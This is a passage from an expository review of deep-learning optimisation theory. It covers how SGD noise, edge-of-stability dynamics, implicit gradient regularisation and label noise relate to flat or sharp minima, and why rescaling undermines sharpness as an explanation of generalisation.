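If any kind of noise led to flat minima, full-batch gradient descent with artificial noise should find them too. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at batch size 16 with three kinds of noisy gradient descent. The first gave each training example a random Gaussian weight at every step. The second added Gaussian noise to the gradient using only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance matrix, which discards the correlations between parameters. The third added Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions.

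Of the three kinds of noise, only random example weights kept sharpness well below 2/η, as SGD did. With the other two, sharpness rose to about 2/η, as in ordinary gradient descent. Random example weights change the curvature of the loss at each step as well as its gradient, as drawing a batch does, whereas noise added directly to the gradient leaves the curvature unchanged.

This is a problem for the simpler diffusion models, but it does not show that Gaussian noise is the wrong model. The successful method also used Gaussian noise, since a sum of per-example gradients with Gaussian coefficients is itself Gaussian. It differed from the simpler models because its noise kept the correlations between weights and came with a matching change in curvature. The comparison cannot show which of these two properties was essential.

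### A formula for the gap

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains the lower plateau by adding gradient noise to the four-stage cycle of Damian and colleagues. Each step now also kicks the weights along the top eigenvector u:

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ,

where ζ is the part of the gradient noise that lies along u. Its average is zero and its variance is σ_u².

At equilibrium, two averages have to stay constant. Sharpness stops rising when the swings are just large enough to cancel progressive sharpening, so α = ½β E[x²], or E[x²] = 2α/β. The swings keep that size when

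E[x²] = (1 + ηy)² E[x²] + η²σ_u².

This treats x and y as uncorrelated. Since ηy is small, (1 + ηy)² is about 1 + 2ηy, which gives y = −ησ_u²/(2E[x²]). Substituting 2α/β for E[x²] gives the distance by which sharpness falls short of 2/η:

ΔS = ηβσ_u²/(4α).

Oscillations must reach a certain size to hold back progressive sharpening. Gradient descent can sustain them only at the edge of instability, where sharpness is 2/η. In SGD, gradient noise produces part of the oscillation, so sharpness settles at a lower value. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, with σ_u² roughly proportional to 1/b, so the gap below 2/η is larger. With the earlier values of η, α and β, a noise variance of 0.4 at batch size 50 would give a gap of 20, and at batch size 500 the gap would be 2.

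The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, squared loss and η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 under gradient descent, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, sharpness fell much further, from about 202 under gradient descent to 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap between gradient descent and minibatch sharpness shrank with batch size as b^(−1.27), whereas the theory predicts b^(−1). The measured noise variance shrank as b^(−1.21), so the gap was close to proportional to the noise variance, as the formula predicts.

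The size of the gap is harder to check because the theory needs α at a reference point on the constrained path, while the experiments could measure it only at the oscillating weights, where it was often negative. The experiments therefore test how the gap changes with batch size, but not its predicted size. The formula has η in the numerator, yet the measured gap at batch size 200 fell from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. The paper's explanation is that α and β also change with the learning rate. This is reasonable, but it means that the formula cannot predict the effect of η without new measurements.

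Andreyev and Beneventano plotted the gap between sharpness and 2/η against batch size in their experiments and found no consistent power law. The derivation of a 1/b law assumes moderate noise and a loss landscape that stays the same during the equilibrium, so the law may hold only when batches are fairly large.

The two papers also disagree about the role of curvature. In the gap formula, the Hessian is the same for every batch, and gradient noise is enough to lower sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that noise which affects only the gradients leaves sharpness at 2/η. Both accounts can explain why equally strong noise in all directions fails to lower sharpness, since hardly any of that noise lies along u. Adding noise only along u to full-batch gradient descent could distinguish them. The gap formula predicts that sharpness would then settle below 2/η, and Andreyev and Beneventano's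 account predicts that it would not.

### Cross-entropy and momentum

The evidence is less clear for cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers and language models use. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* repeated the convolutional experiment with cross-entropy. Sharpness peaked at about 95, well below the limit of 200, then fell to about 15. Changing the batch size or switching to full-batch training made little difference. The learning rate may be part of the reason, since a higher one would have put the limit below the peak. Cohen and colleagues did reach the edge of stability with cross-entropy at higher learning rates. But on a small dataset that the network can fit almost perfectly, the late fall in sharpness can stop the limit from having any effect.

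Measurements of Batch Sharpness confirm that momentum lowers the curvature limit for small batches and raises it for large ones. Write m for the momentum coefficient, which is the share of the previous update that carries over to the next one. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Batch Sharpness settled near 2(1 + m)/η for large batches, but near 2(1 − m)/η for small ones, which meant 16 or fewer out of 8,000 images. For one weight whose minibatch curvature has mean a and variance σ_b², the highest stable learning rate satisfies

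1/η_max = a/(2(1 + m)) + σ_b²/(2a(1 − m)).

Momentum shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. In the example with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8, a momentum of 0.9 raises the highest stable learning rate of gradient descent from 1 to 1.9. For SGD with one example per step, it lowers the limit from 0.55 to 0.12, because momentum carries noisy steps forward and their errors build up.

The paper checked that these plateaus were real limits by changing settings mid-run. With batches of 16, raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.95 caused a catapult, as did raising the learning rate or cutting the batch size. SGD without momentum reached about the same sharpness when its learning rate was η/(1 − m), although the weights followed a different path. No theorem yet links Batch Sharpness directly to instability under momentum. The experiments again used squared loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the largest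 network was ResNet18, which is small by current standards. Measuring how curvature varies across examples in a very large model would take too much computation.

### Adam and the limits of local curvature

Adam needs a different limit because it gives each weight its own step size. It replaces the gradient with a running average and divides each weight's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradients. The constants β₁ and β₂, typically 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly the two averages change. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the resulting scaling factors. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, start from the known result that Adam is unstable on a quadratic loss when

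λ_max(DH) > (2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

The limit thus applies to curvature after rescaling by D, and D changes throughout training. When gradients stay small, the average of squared gradients decays and the effective learning rate grows. Once the rescaled curvature crosses the limit, the loss spikes. The spike's large gradients raise the average, which lowers the effective learning rate again.

Tang and colleagues trained six small networks, including three Transformers, with many combinations of β₁ and β₂. Regular loss spikes appeared when 1 − β₂ was below a roughly fixed multiple of 1 − β₁. For a Transformer learning modular division with β₁ = 0.9, spikes appeared when β₂ was above about 0.73, far below the usual 0.999. A quadratic loss gave the wrong boundary, with 1 − β₂ proportional to about the cube of 1 − β₁.

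To find out why, they measured the loss along the direction of Adam's steps shortly before spikes. The loss was close to quadratic only in a narrow core, with much steeper walls on either side, and the core had shrunk to about the size of a typical update. Simple losses of the form |x|ⁿ with n greater than 2, which have similarly steep walls, reproduced the nearly linear boundary. Tang and colleagues trace the shape to cross-entropy. When a network is confident, the Hessian at the minimum is close to zero, but moving the weights slightly can make the loss on some examples grow exponentially.

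A minimum can therefore have low sharpness and still be too narrow for the steps an optimiser takes. This affects every result that equates flatness with a small Hessian eigenvalue, at least for networks trained with cross-entropy. Tang and colleagues did not vary the batch size, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* leaves Adam to future work, so it is still unknown whether a measure like Batch Sharpness settles at a predictable level under Adam.

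## Third view: SGD reduces gradient variation, and flatness follows only sometimes

The first two views explain how SGD leaves sharp minima, through random kicks or through instability. The third describes what SGD does while it stays near minima. The minima of a large network form connected sets, and SGD drifts slowly along such a set towards solutions where the gradient varies little from batch to batch. The drift ends at a flat solution if gradient variation and curvature rise and fall together, but it can end at a sharp one if they don't.

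### The loss that finite steps descend

The argument compares SGD with gradient flow, which is descent in infinitely small steps. Write g for the full-batch gradient at the current weights and H for the Hessian. A gradient descent step moves the weights by −ηg. Gradient flow over the same time η moves them by about −ηg + ½η²Hg, because the slope changes along the way. A smooth path through the points that gradient descent visits therefore needs an extra force to cancel ½η²Hg. Since the gradient of |∇L|² is 2Hg, adding a small penalty to the loss supplies that force:

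L(θ) + (η/4)|∇L(θ)|².

For one weight with curvature h and ηh = 0.2, one gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.8. Over time η, gradient flow on L multiplies it by 0.819, and gradient flow on the modified loss by 0.803. Barrett and Dherin called this effect implicit gradient regularisation because the penalty is not added to the loss explicitly.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended the result to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). They assumed that each example appears exactly once per epoch, which gives m = N/b batches with gradients g_j and Hessians H_j.

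1. Each batch computes its gradient at the point where earlier batches have left the weights. To second order, the epoch moves the weights by −η Σ g_j plus η² times the sum of H_j g_k over all pairs in which batch k came before batch j.
2. Averaged over all orders of the batches, each pair counts half the time, so the second term becomes ½η² times the sum of H_j g_k over all pairs with j ≠ k.
3. Gradient flow on L for the same total time gives the same expression, except that its sum includes the pairs with j = k.
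4. SGD lacks those pairs because a batch's gradient stays fixed during its own step. The missing amount, −½η² Σ H_j g_j, is what a penalty on the squared minibatch gradient would produce.

On average, then, SGD follows gradient flow on

L(θ) + (η/4) E|∇L_B(θ)|².

The penalty splits into a full-gradient term and a batch-variance term:

(η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4b) · (N − b)/(N − 1) · Tr(C),

where C is again the covariance of the individual gradients. Full-batch training has only the first term. At a minimum of L the first term vanishes, so only the second can favour one minimum over another. If the network fits every example exactly, C is zero as well and the penalty expresses no preference. The third view therefore needs some examples whose gradients stay nonzero, and the simplest reason for that is label noise, the part of a label that no function the network can learn will predict.

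In *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (2021, first presented at a workshop in 2018), Roberts had found the same variance penalty by comparing two half-batch steps with two full-batch steps, and had tied it to generalisation without mentioning curvature. A training step lowers the training loss more than the test loss, because part of the gradient comes from chance features of the training sample. The expected difference is η Tr(C)/N, so keeping Tr(C) small slows overfitting. With η = 0.1, Tr(C) = 100 and N = 50,000, the generalisation gap widens by 0.0002 per step.

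This calculation is exact to first order only while the weights are independent of the training data. Roberts notes that the mean gradients on training and test data soon diverge, which adds a second source of overfitting. The bound on the generalisation gap in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) has a similar limitation, because SGD's implicit penalty reduces only one of the bound's two parts.

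### Tests on image classifiers

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty by adding it explicitly to the loss. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 for 6,400 epochs, without momentum. At a low learning rate of 1/512, adding the penalty with η replaced by 1/64 clearly raised test accuracy. This coefficient worked best, and the same value was the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. In ordinary training, the learning rate with the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one with the highest training accuracy. The two learning rates were equal when the explicit penalty was added. This is good evidence that a penalty on minibatch gradients accounts for much of the benefit of a high learning rate in this network.

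In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues tested the diffusion model by replacing each step of size η with n steps of size η/n on the same minibatch. To first order, this leaves the noise scale unchanged but makes the implicit penalty n times weaker. With the step size tuned for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16, so the noise scale alone cannot explain generalisation here. The result fits the third view, but it also fits the second, because smaller steps overshoot less.

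*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) reports a further sign of the penalty. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients grew when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, as expected if a lower learning rate weakens the penalty on them. But progressive sharpening also resumes after such a cut, and this sharpening could enlarge the gradients by itself.

### Drift along a set of minima

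The two-weight network with output uvx shows how the drift works. Keep x = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, but let each step draw a fresh label equal to 1 plus noise of variance σ². The minima are still the pairs with uv = 1, where sharpness is u² + v². If e is the label minus the output on a given step, SGD adds ηev to u and ηeu to v. Multiplying out gives an exact result:

u_new² − v_new² = (1 − η²e²)(u² − v²).

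Each error slightly shrinks the difference between u² and v², whatever its sign. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the difference halves about every 7,000 steps. A run that reaches the minimum at u = 2, v = 0.5, where sharpness is 4.25, therefore drifts towards u = v = 1, where sharpness is 2. The modified loss predicts the same rate. Full-batch gradient descent on the average label has zero error everywhere on the curve uv = 1, so it stops at whichever point on the curve it reaches.

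Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, simulated nearly the same model. Their SGD runs fell quickly onto the curve of minima and then moved slowly along it to u = v = 1 or u = v = −1. In this model, penalising gradient variation also penalises curvature, because the gradient variance, σ²(u² + v²), is σ² times the sharpness.

### Equal and unequal label noise

The match between variance and curvature can fail when a network has several outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Σ the covariance of the label noise across outputs. With squared loss, at a minimum where the only remaining errors are label noise independent of the input,

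Tr(C) = E Tr(Σ J Jᵀ) and Tr(H) = E Tr(J Jᵀ).

If the noise is isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and equally strong in every output direction, then Σ = σ²I and the gradient variance is σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The minimum with the least gradient variation is then the flattest by that measure. If the noise is unequal, curvature from the noisier outputs counts more towards the variance.

For example, suppose a two-layer linear network W₂W₁x has to copy two independent inputs of variance 1, and the label noise has standard deviation 1.4 on the first output and 0.2 on the second. At one minimum, both matrices are the identity. At another, W₁ is diagonal with entries 1.18 and 0.45, and W₂ is its inverse.

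| Minimum | Gradient variance, Tr(C) | Hessian trace | Sharpness (largest eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers equal to the identity | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Layers rescaled to suit the noise | 6.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 |

Rescaling the network weakens the path by which errors on the noisy output reach the first layer, and strengthens the path for the quiet output. This lowers the gradient variance by a fifth. But curvature doesn't depend on the noise, and the strengthened path is steep, so sharpness more than triples. The third view therefore predicts that SGD will end at the sharper minimum.

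The numbers 1.18 and 0.45 are the fourth roots of the two noise variances. Arditi and colleagues derived this fourth-root law for linear networks and found that SGD followed it closely with 16 outputs. They also rewrote each trainable weight matrix as a product of two matrices. The network could still express the same functions, but SGD now drove these weights to zero. The preferred solution depends on how the network is parametrised as well as on the data.

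### One sharpness for every starting point

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* The paper studies linear networks of any depth, trained with squared loss on labels y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the network's function unchanged. The set of global minima therefore contains arbitrarily sharp solutions, with sharpness measured by the trace of the Hessian.

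They then found the minima with the least gradient variation, which the modified loss favours as the learning rate approaches zero. These minima all have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so sharpness at the end of training should not depend on the starting weights. It is the lowest possible if and only if the label noise is isotropic. Otherwise it grows with the ratio κ of the largest noise variance to the smallest, at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ. With two outputs and one noise standard deviation 100 times the other, their formula gives a very deep network a Hessian trace about 25 times the lowest possible.

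If the data determine the final sharpness, SGD has to sharpen a run that starts below that value and flatten one that starts above it. This could explain why some researchers find that SGD moves toward flat regions and others find that it moves toward sharp ones. The sharpening here comes from minibatch noise, so it differs from the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues measured in full-batch training.

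The effects in the experiments go in the direction the theory predicts. In a three-layer linear network, SGD settled at the minimal sharpness when both outputs had equal noise, and at a sharper solution when the noise standard deviations were 10 and 0.1. When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through such a run, the sharpening stopped. This is their strongest test because the switch removed only the batch variation, but they report it only for linear networks.

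Two-layer ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a one-block transformer also ended up sharper when the noise was unequal. The trend held with both squared loss and cross-entropy. It levelled off at extreme imbalances, which Xu and colleagues attribute to SGD needing a long time to reach the sharpest minima. Most of these networks had only four hidden units and were trained to imitate a network with 100. The largest had 128 hidden units and was trained on MNIST with artificial noise in the labels.

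The comparisons confound the balance of the noise with its total amount, because every output in the equal-noise runs had the larger of the two noise levels. Only the balance matters in the linear theory, but that may not be true of a ReLU network or a transformer. The paper measures sharpness, not test error, so it doesn't show whether the sharper solutions generalise worse.

### Constructions with sharp minima, saddles and maxima

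*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) constructs loss functions on which this happens. In the simplest, the loss is ½xw², where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −½, so w = 0 is a local maximum and gradient descent moves away from it. At a learning rate of η = 1, each SGD step multiplies w by 0 or 3, so almost every run soon lands exactly on the maximum and stays there. At learning rates below 0.5, SGD escapes the maximum.

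Their example with sharp minima has two weights and four minima. Two minima have a Hessian trace of 8 − 2a and the other two 8 + 10a, for a positive constant a. Batch noise acts only on the first weight, in proportion to its size, so it vanishes at the two sharper minima, where that weight is zero. Ziyin and colleagues proved that with strong enough noise, SGD can converge only to the sharper pair. This is weaker evidence against the flat-minima account than it seems, because the sharper minima also have lower loss. At a = 1, the loss is −1 at the sharper minima and −0.25 at the flatter ones.

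The third example is a very small neural network with output w₂(w₁x)². Its only input is x = 1, with a label of −1 or 2 chosen at random. At η = 0.001, SGD found the global minima, where the squared error averages 2.25. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs converged to a saddle point at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the squared error averages 2.5 and every example's gradient is zero. At this learning rate, the penalty in the modified loss is at least 0.43 at any global minimum and zero at the saddle, so the modified loss is lower at the saddle (2.5) than at any global minimum (at least 2.68).

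These constructions refute any claim that SGD prefers flat minima on every loss function, but they don't show how often real networks resemble them. Ziyin and colleagues call the constructions toy examples far from practice.

### Replies from the first two views

Defenders of the diffusion account accept the modified loss but expect it to favour flatness in practice. Huang and Deng argue that SGD's noise aligns with the Hessian, so reducing gradient variance typically leads to flat regions. They grant that anisotropic label noise can reverse this effect. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) derives penalties on the same two quantities for SGD with momentum and interprets both as favouring flatter regions. If the defenders are right, the dispute is about how unequal the noise is in real tasks.

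A stronger reply applies to classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss on ordinary labels. At a minimum where the network's probabilities match the true ones, C equals the Hessian, as the diffusion model assumes. Gradient variance then equals the Hessian trace, however unequally the uncertainty is spread over the classes. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models sharpen because common words such as "the" are easy to predict and nouns are not. In a well-calibrated language model, that imbalance should not produce low variance without low curvature. Their cross-entropy experiments used artificially distorted labels, which don't satisfy the calibration condition. Their explanation could still hold for poorly calibrated models, but nobody has tested it on a large one.

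The objection from the second view is that SGD can drift towards sharper minima only until those minima become unstable. In the copying example, the sharper minimum has a largest eigenvalue of 6.4, so even full-batch gradient descent could not stay there at a learning rate above 0.31. Xu and colleagues concede that a very large learning rate may suppress the sharpening, and that their theory cannot explain the edge of stability. The two views are compatible, because the linear stability thresholds apply most cleanly to minima that fit every example, where the variance penalty vanishes, and the penalty matters where errors remain. Beneventano co-wrote both the paper that introduced Batch Sharpness and the paper on label noise.

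### How far the small-step theory reaches

The modified loss keeps only the first terms of a series in powers of the learning rate, and the later terms can be too large to ignore. For a quadratic minibatch loss, the next term is (η²/6) E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B], which contains the numerator of Batch Sharpness. When Batch Sharpness is 2/η, this term is a third larger than the penalty before it, at any learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues note that the second-order term pushes towards flatter solutions, but they leave it out of their analysis. For a single weight with curvature h, the series diverges once ηh exceeds 1, because each step then crosses to the other side of the minimum, which smooth descent cannot do. The theory therefore does not cover the oscillating regime in which Andreyev and Beneventano found that SGD spends much of training.

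The epoch-long derivation also assumes that ηN/b is small, but it is about 24 at the learning rate that worked best for Smith and colleagues. They call the assumption extreme and rely on experiments to show that the penalty still matters at practical settings.

SGD also reduces gradient variation slowly. In the two-weight model, the drift per step is proportional to η²/b, so at η = 0.01 and b = 128 the difference between the squared weights would take almost 900,000 steps to halve. Arditi and colleagues ran some of their small linear networks for two million steps. A practical run may end long before it reaches the solution with the least gradient variation, and its final sharpness would then still depend on where it started.

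There is also no proof that SGD converges to the minimisers of the modified loss, even in linear networks. Arditi and colleagues found clear mismatches when the noise and the inputs varied along different axes, and they say nobody yet knows in general when the modified loss predicts where SGD ends up.

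## Fourth view: sharpness cannot by itself explain generalisation

The first three views concern which minima SGD reaches. They bear on test error only if flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that this cannot be true of sharpness as researchers usually measure it. One can change a trained network's weights to make the minimum as sharp as one likes while the network still computes the same function, and so has the same test error.

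### Rescaling a network

The smallest example is a two-weight network with output uvx and a target of 1. At its minima, the second derivatives of the loss are v² in u and u² in v, and the mixed derivative is 1, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v². Sharpness is therefore 2 at u = v = 1 and 100.01 at u = 10, v = 0.1. Both networks return x for every input x, so they have the same error on any test set.

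Larger networks have the same freedom if their hidden units use the ReLU function, max(0, z). Multiplying z by a positive number α multiplies the output by α, so the network's function is unchanged if all the first-layer weights are multiplied by α and all the second-layer weights are divided by α. The loss's second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those within the second layer grow by α², and the mixed ones stay the same. If the second derivative for one second-layer weight is 1, setting α = 100 raises it to 10,000, and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is then at least 10,000.

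Measuring sharpness in many directions instead of one does not help. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian of a deeper ReLU network has r nonzero eigenvalues, rescaling can make at least r − n of them arbitrarily large at once, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

The trace differs in that rescaling cannot reduce it below a certain value. If the two layers contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace, rescaling changes the total to T₁/α² + α²T₂, which has no upper limit but never falls below 2√(T₁T₂). The argument therefore proves that good solutions can be sharp, but it does not show whether bad solutions can be as flat as good ones.

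Flatness measures that don't use the Hessian have similar problems. Dinh and colleagues interpret Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant loss, and show that this region has infinite volume around every minimum of a ReLU network. In the two-weight case, it is an infinitely long strip along the curve uv = 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured finite boxes, but rescaling changes the volume of these boxes unless the two layers have the same number of weights. Rescaling also affects measures based on the largest rise in loss within a ball around the minimum. Shrinking the first layer enough brings the point where all that layer's weights are zero into the ball, and the rise is large because the network's output is constant there. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem when the search covers only a random subspace, a variant that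 Keskar and colleagues also used.

Changing the variables can even reverse which of two minima is sharper. For example, suppose a loss in one weight θ has minima at θ = 1, with curvature 4, and at θ = 8, with curvature 1. Writing θ = φ³ multiplies each curvature by the square of dθ/dφ, which gives 36 at the first minimum and 144 at the second. Engineers routinely make such changes of variable. Weight normalisation replaces a weight vector w by s·v/|v|, so doubling v leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature in v by four. Rescaling v can therefore make any nonzero curvature in v arbitrarily small or large without changing the function.

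Dinh and colleagues concluded only that flatness means little until one has specified the parametrisation. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) counts this objection among the critical limitations of explanations based on flat minima. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of a newer optimiser, notes that differences in scale often arise between models trained by different optimisers. The problem can therefore occur without deliberate rescaling.

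### SGD depends on the weights

Defenders of flatness can reply that SGD updates weights, not functions. At η = 0.1, the stability limit on sharpness is 20, so SGD can stay at u = v = 1 but not at u = 10, v = 0.1, although both solutions represent the same function.

On this reply, the earlier views' claims about where SGD ends up still hold, because SGD updates the raw weights and sharpness in those weights is therefore the right quantity for that question. But the reply does not explain why the solutions that SGD reaches generalise. Even if u = 10, v = 0.1 is excluded, SGD can still reach the same function at u = v = 1.

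Stability can affect test error only if it rules out every set of weights that computes a given function, which happens when even the flattest of them is too sharp. If the target in the two-weight network is a positive number c, the flattest minimum is u = v = √c, with sharpness 2c. At η = 0.1, gradient descent can therefore settle only on functions with a slope of at most 10.

Ma and Ying's bound on test error, from the second view, generalises this. The first layer's weights W₁ multiply the input x. If g is the gradient of the output f with respect to the product W₁x, then the gradient with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ and the gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀg. It follows that

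|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W₁‖/|x|) · |∇f with respect to W₁|,

where ‖W₁‖ is the most by which W₁ can stretch a vector. At a flat minimum that fits every example under squared loss, the gradient on the right is small, so the output changes slowly as the input changes. But rescaling can make ‖W₁‖ as large as one likes. Flatness therefore constrains the function only in combination with the size of the weights.

Low sensitivity to the input might then be the cause of good generalisation, with sharpness merely correlated with sensitivity. Grosse (2022) speculated about this possibility in the lecture *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*. Dinh and colleagues had already noted that sensitivity depends on how one scales the inputs. This is a milder problem, since two networks trained on the same data usually share the same input scale.

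### Measures that rescaling does not change

The other main reply is to fix the sharpness measure. The PAC-Bayes bound offers a way to do this, because its penalty is a divergence between two distributions over weights. Grosse points out that reparametrising the weights leaves this divergence unchanged if both distributions are transformed in the same way. Scale matters only because the usual argument adds the same amount of noise to every weight. Most fixes let the noise, or the search region, grow with the size of the weights.

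For the two-weight network, all the repaired measures below give the same value at both points.

| Measure | Formula for output uvx | u = v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | u² + v² | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise in loss within a ball of radius 0.1 | searched over (u, v) | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive sharpness, radius 0.1 | searched over relative changes in u and v | 0.011 | 0.011 |
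| Matrix-normalised sharpness | 2\|uv\| | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness of the second layer | v² · u² | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetry-quotient flatness | curvature in the product uv | 1 | 1 |

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss when each weight can change in proportion to its own size. If the loss depends only on the product of two weights, u and v, changing them to u(1 + a) and v(1 + b) makes the product uv(1 + a)(1 + b), so for a fixed uv the loss depends only on a and b. In the paper's tests, adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the generalisation gap, against 0.17 for the unadapted version. The measure has three weaknesses.

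- A weight at zero cannot move at all. To keep the calculation stable, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every weight's allowance, which makes the invariance approximate. Keskar and colleagues' box had a similar constant, which is why Dinh's argument still applied to it.
- Biases, the constants that a network adds to a unit's input, need a fixed allowance. Otherwise, the measure changes under shifts that leave the loss unchanged.
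- The theorem that links adaptive sharpness to test loss contains a second term, which grows with the ordinary norm of the weights. Rescaling changes that term even though it leaves adaptive sharpness alone.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, start from the PAC-Bayes bound and choose the best blur for each layer. Let H_l be the sum of the second derivatives in layer l's weights W_l. Blur of variance σ² adds about H_l σ² to the training loss and |W_l|²/(2λσ²) to the penalty, where λ is a constant in the bound. The best σ² balances the two, and the remaining cost is proportional to

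Σ √(|W_l|² H_l), summing over layers.

This is matrix-normalised sharpness. It is invariant to rescaling whole layers but not single hidden units. In one of their examples, dividing a unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 raises the norm of the second matrix from 13.2 to 86.6. They therefore give each row and column its own blur, which removes the dependence on unit scaling, but the measure then has no simple formula and must be found by solving an optimisation problem. They also acknowledge that the Gaussian blur is a flaw, since the regions of good weights around real solutions have more complicated shapes.

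Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, look at one layer at a time. If w_s is row s of the layer's weight matrix and H_st the block of second derivatives between rows s and t, relative flatness is

Σ (w_s · w_t) Tr(H_st), summing over all pairs of rows.

Despite the name, a smaller relative flatness means a flatter minimum. The definition uses the identity w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ, where w is the layer's weights, φ is the vector of features that enters the layer, and A is any matrix. Changing the features therefore has the same effect as changing the weights in proportion to their size, so a flat loss means that the network's predictions tolerate small changes in the features. Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into this tolerance and a second term for how well the training examples represent the data.

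The theory of relative flatness gives the clearest account of why and when flatness should matter. It requires the true label to stay the same under small changes in the features. In tests on synthetic data, relative flatness no longer correlated with the generalisation gap when this condition failed. The theory also does not account for label noise, and its bound shrinks only as N^(−2/(4 + m)) for N examples and a layer with m input features. With 50,000 examples and 100 features, that factor is still 0.81.

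A flatness measure can be unaffected by one symmetry but change under another. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studied a shortcut that researchers use in place of relative flatness for a classifier's last layer. Classifiers use the softmax function to turn one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes and a single feature equal to 1, last-layer weights of (0, 1) and (10, 11) therefore give identical probabilities. The exact relative flatness is 0.20 in both cases, but the shortcut gives 0.39 for the first pair and 87 for the second. Subtracting the average weight across classes corrects the shortcut. The problem also affects causal evidence, because researchers have used the shortcut as a training penalty to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo found that the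 uncorrected penalty moved identical classifiers in different directions.

The most general repair treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that gradients and curvature should be defined on this merged space, and Miyagawa's *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) builds a theory of SGD on it. Symmetry-quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian on the merged space. For the two-weight network, that space is the line of products c = uv, where the loss is ½(c − 1)² and the curvature is 1.

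Miyagawa proves that if SGD on this space is linearly stable in mean square, the flatness measure is at most 2b/η, which is 640 for b = 32 and η = 0.1. A small measure limits the function's sensitivity to its inputs, and hence its test error. However, the result is less closely linked to actual training. On the merged space, a step changes c by −η(c − 1), whereas ordinary SGD changes it by about −η(u² + v²)(c − 1). The factor u² + v² is 50 times larger at u = 10, v = 0.1 than at u = v = 1. The stability theorem therefore describes an idealised SGD and does not show that the usual algorithm obeys the same limit.

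The merged space also needs a definition of distance, which the theory takes as given. If the target is 10, the curvature at the minimum is 1 when distance is measured in c and 100 when it is measured in log c. Sharpness no longer depends on how the weights are parametrised, but it now depends on how distance is defined. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes a standard choice, the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast a network's predictions change with its weights. But when a network fits every example under squared loss, the Fisher matrix is proportional to the Hessian. The ratio of the two matrices is then the same in every curved direction of every such minimum, so it cannot rank these minima.

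The bound on test error also has restrictive conditions. It requires squared loss, a perfect fit, and new inputs that nearly all lie close to training inputs. The last condition is unlikely to hold for varied data with many dimensions. It held by construction in Miyagawa's test, where the inputs had four dimensions and the new ones came from small balls around the 25 training points.

### Equal flatness, different test error

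Even a measure that ignores rescaling can give the same value to a function that generalises and one that does not. Take two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, and two ReLU networks:

A(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) and B(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

A and B both fit the data with a Hessian trace of 2. This is the lowest trace possible for any two-layer ReLU network that fits these examples, so no rescaling can make either one flatter by this measure. Yet on the new input (1, 1), A outputs 0 and B outputs 2. A is flatter by the largest eigenvalue, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. If B is the true function, neither measure gives a reason to prefer it.

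Matrix-normalised sharpness does favour B, by 2.4 to 3.4, because A needs larger weights. So a repaired measure may predict test error better partly because it also depends on the size of the weights, which is a different explanation from flatness.

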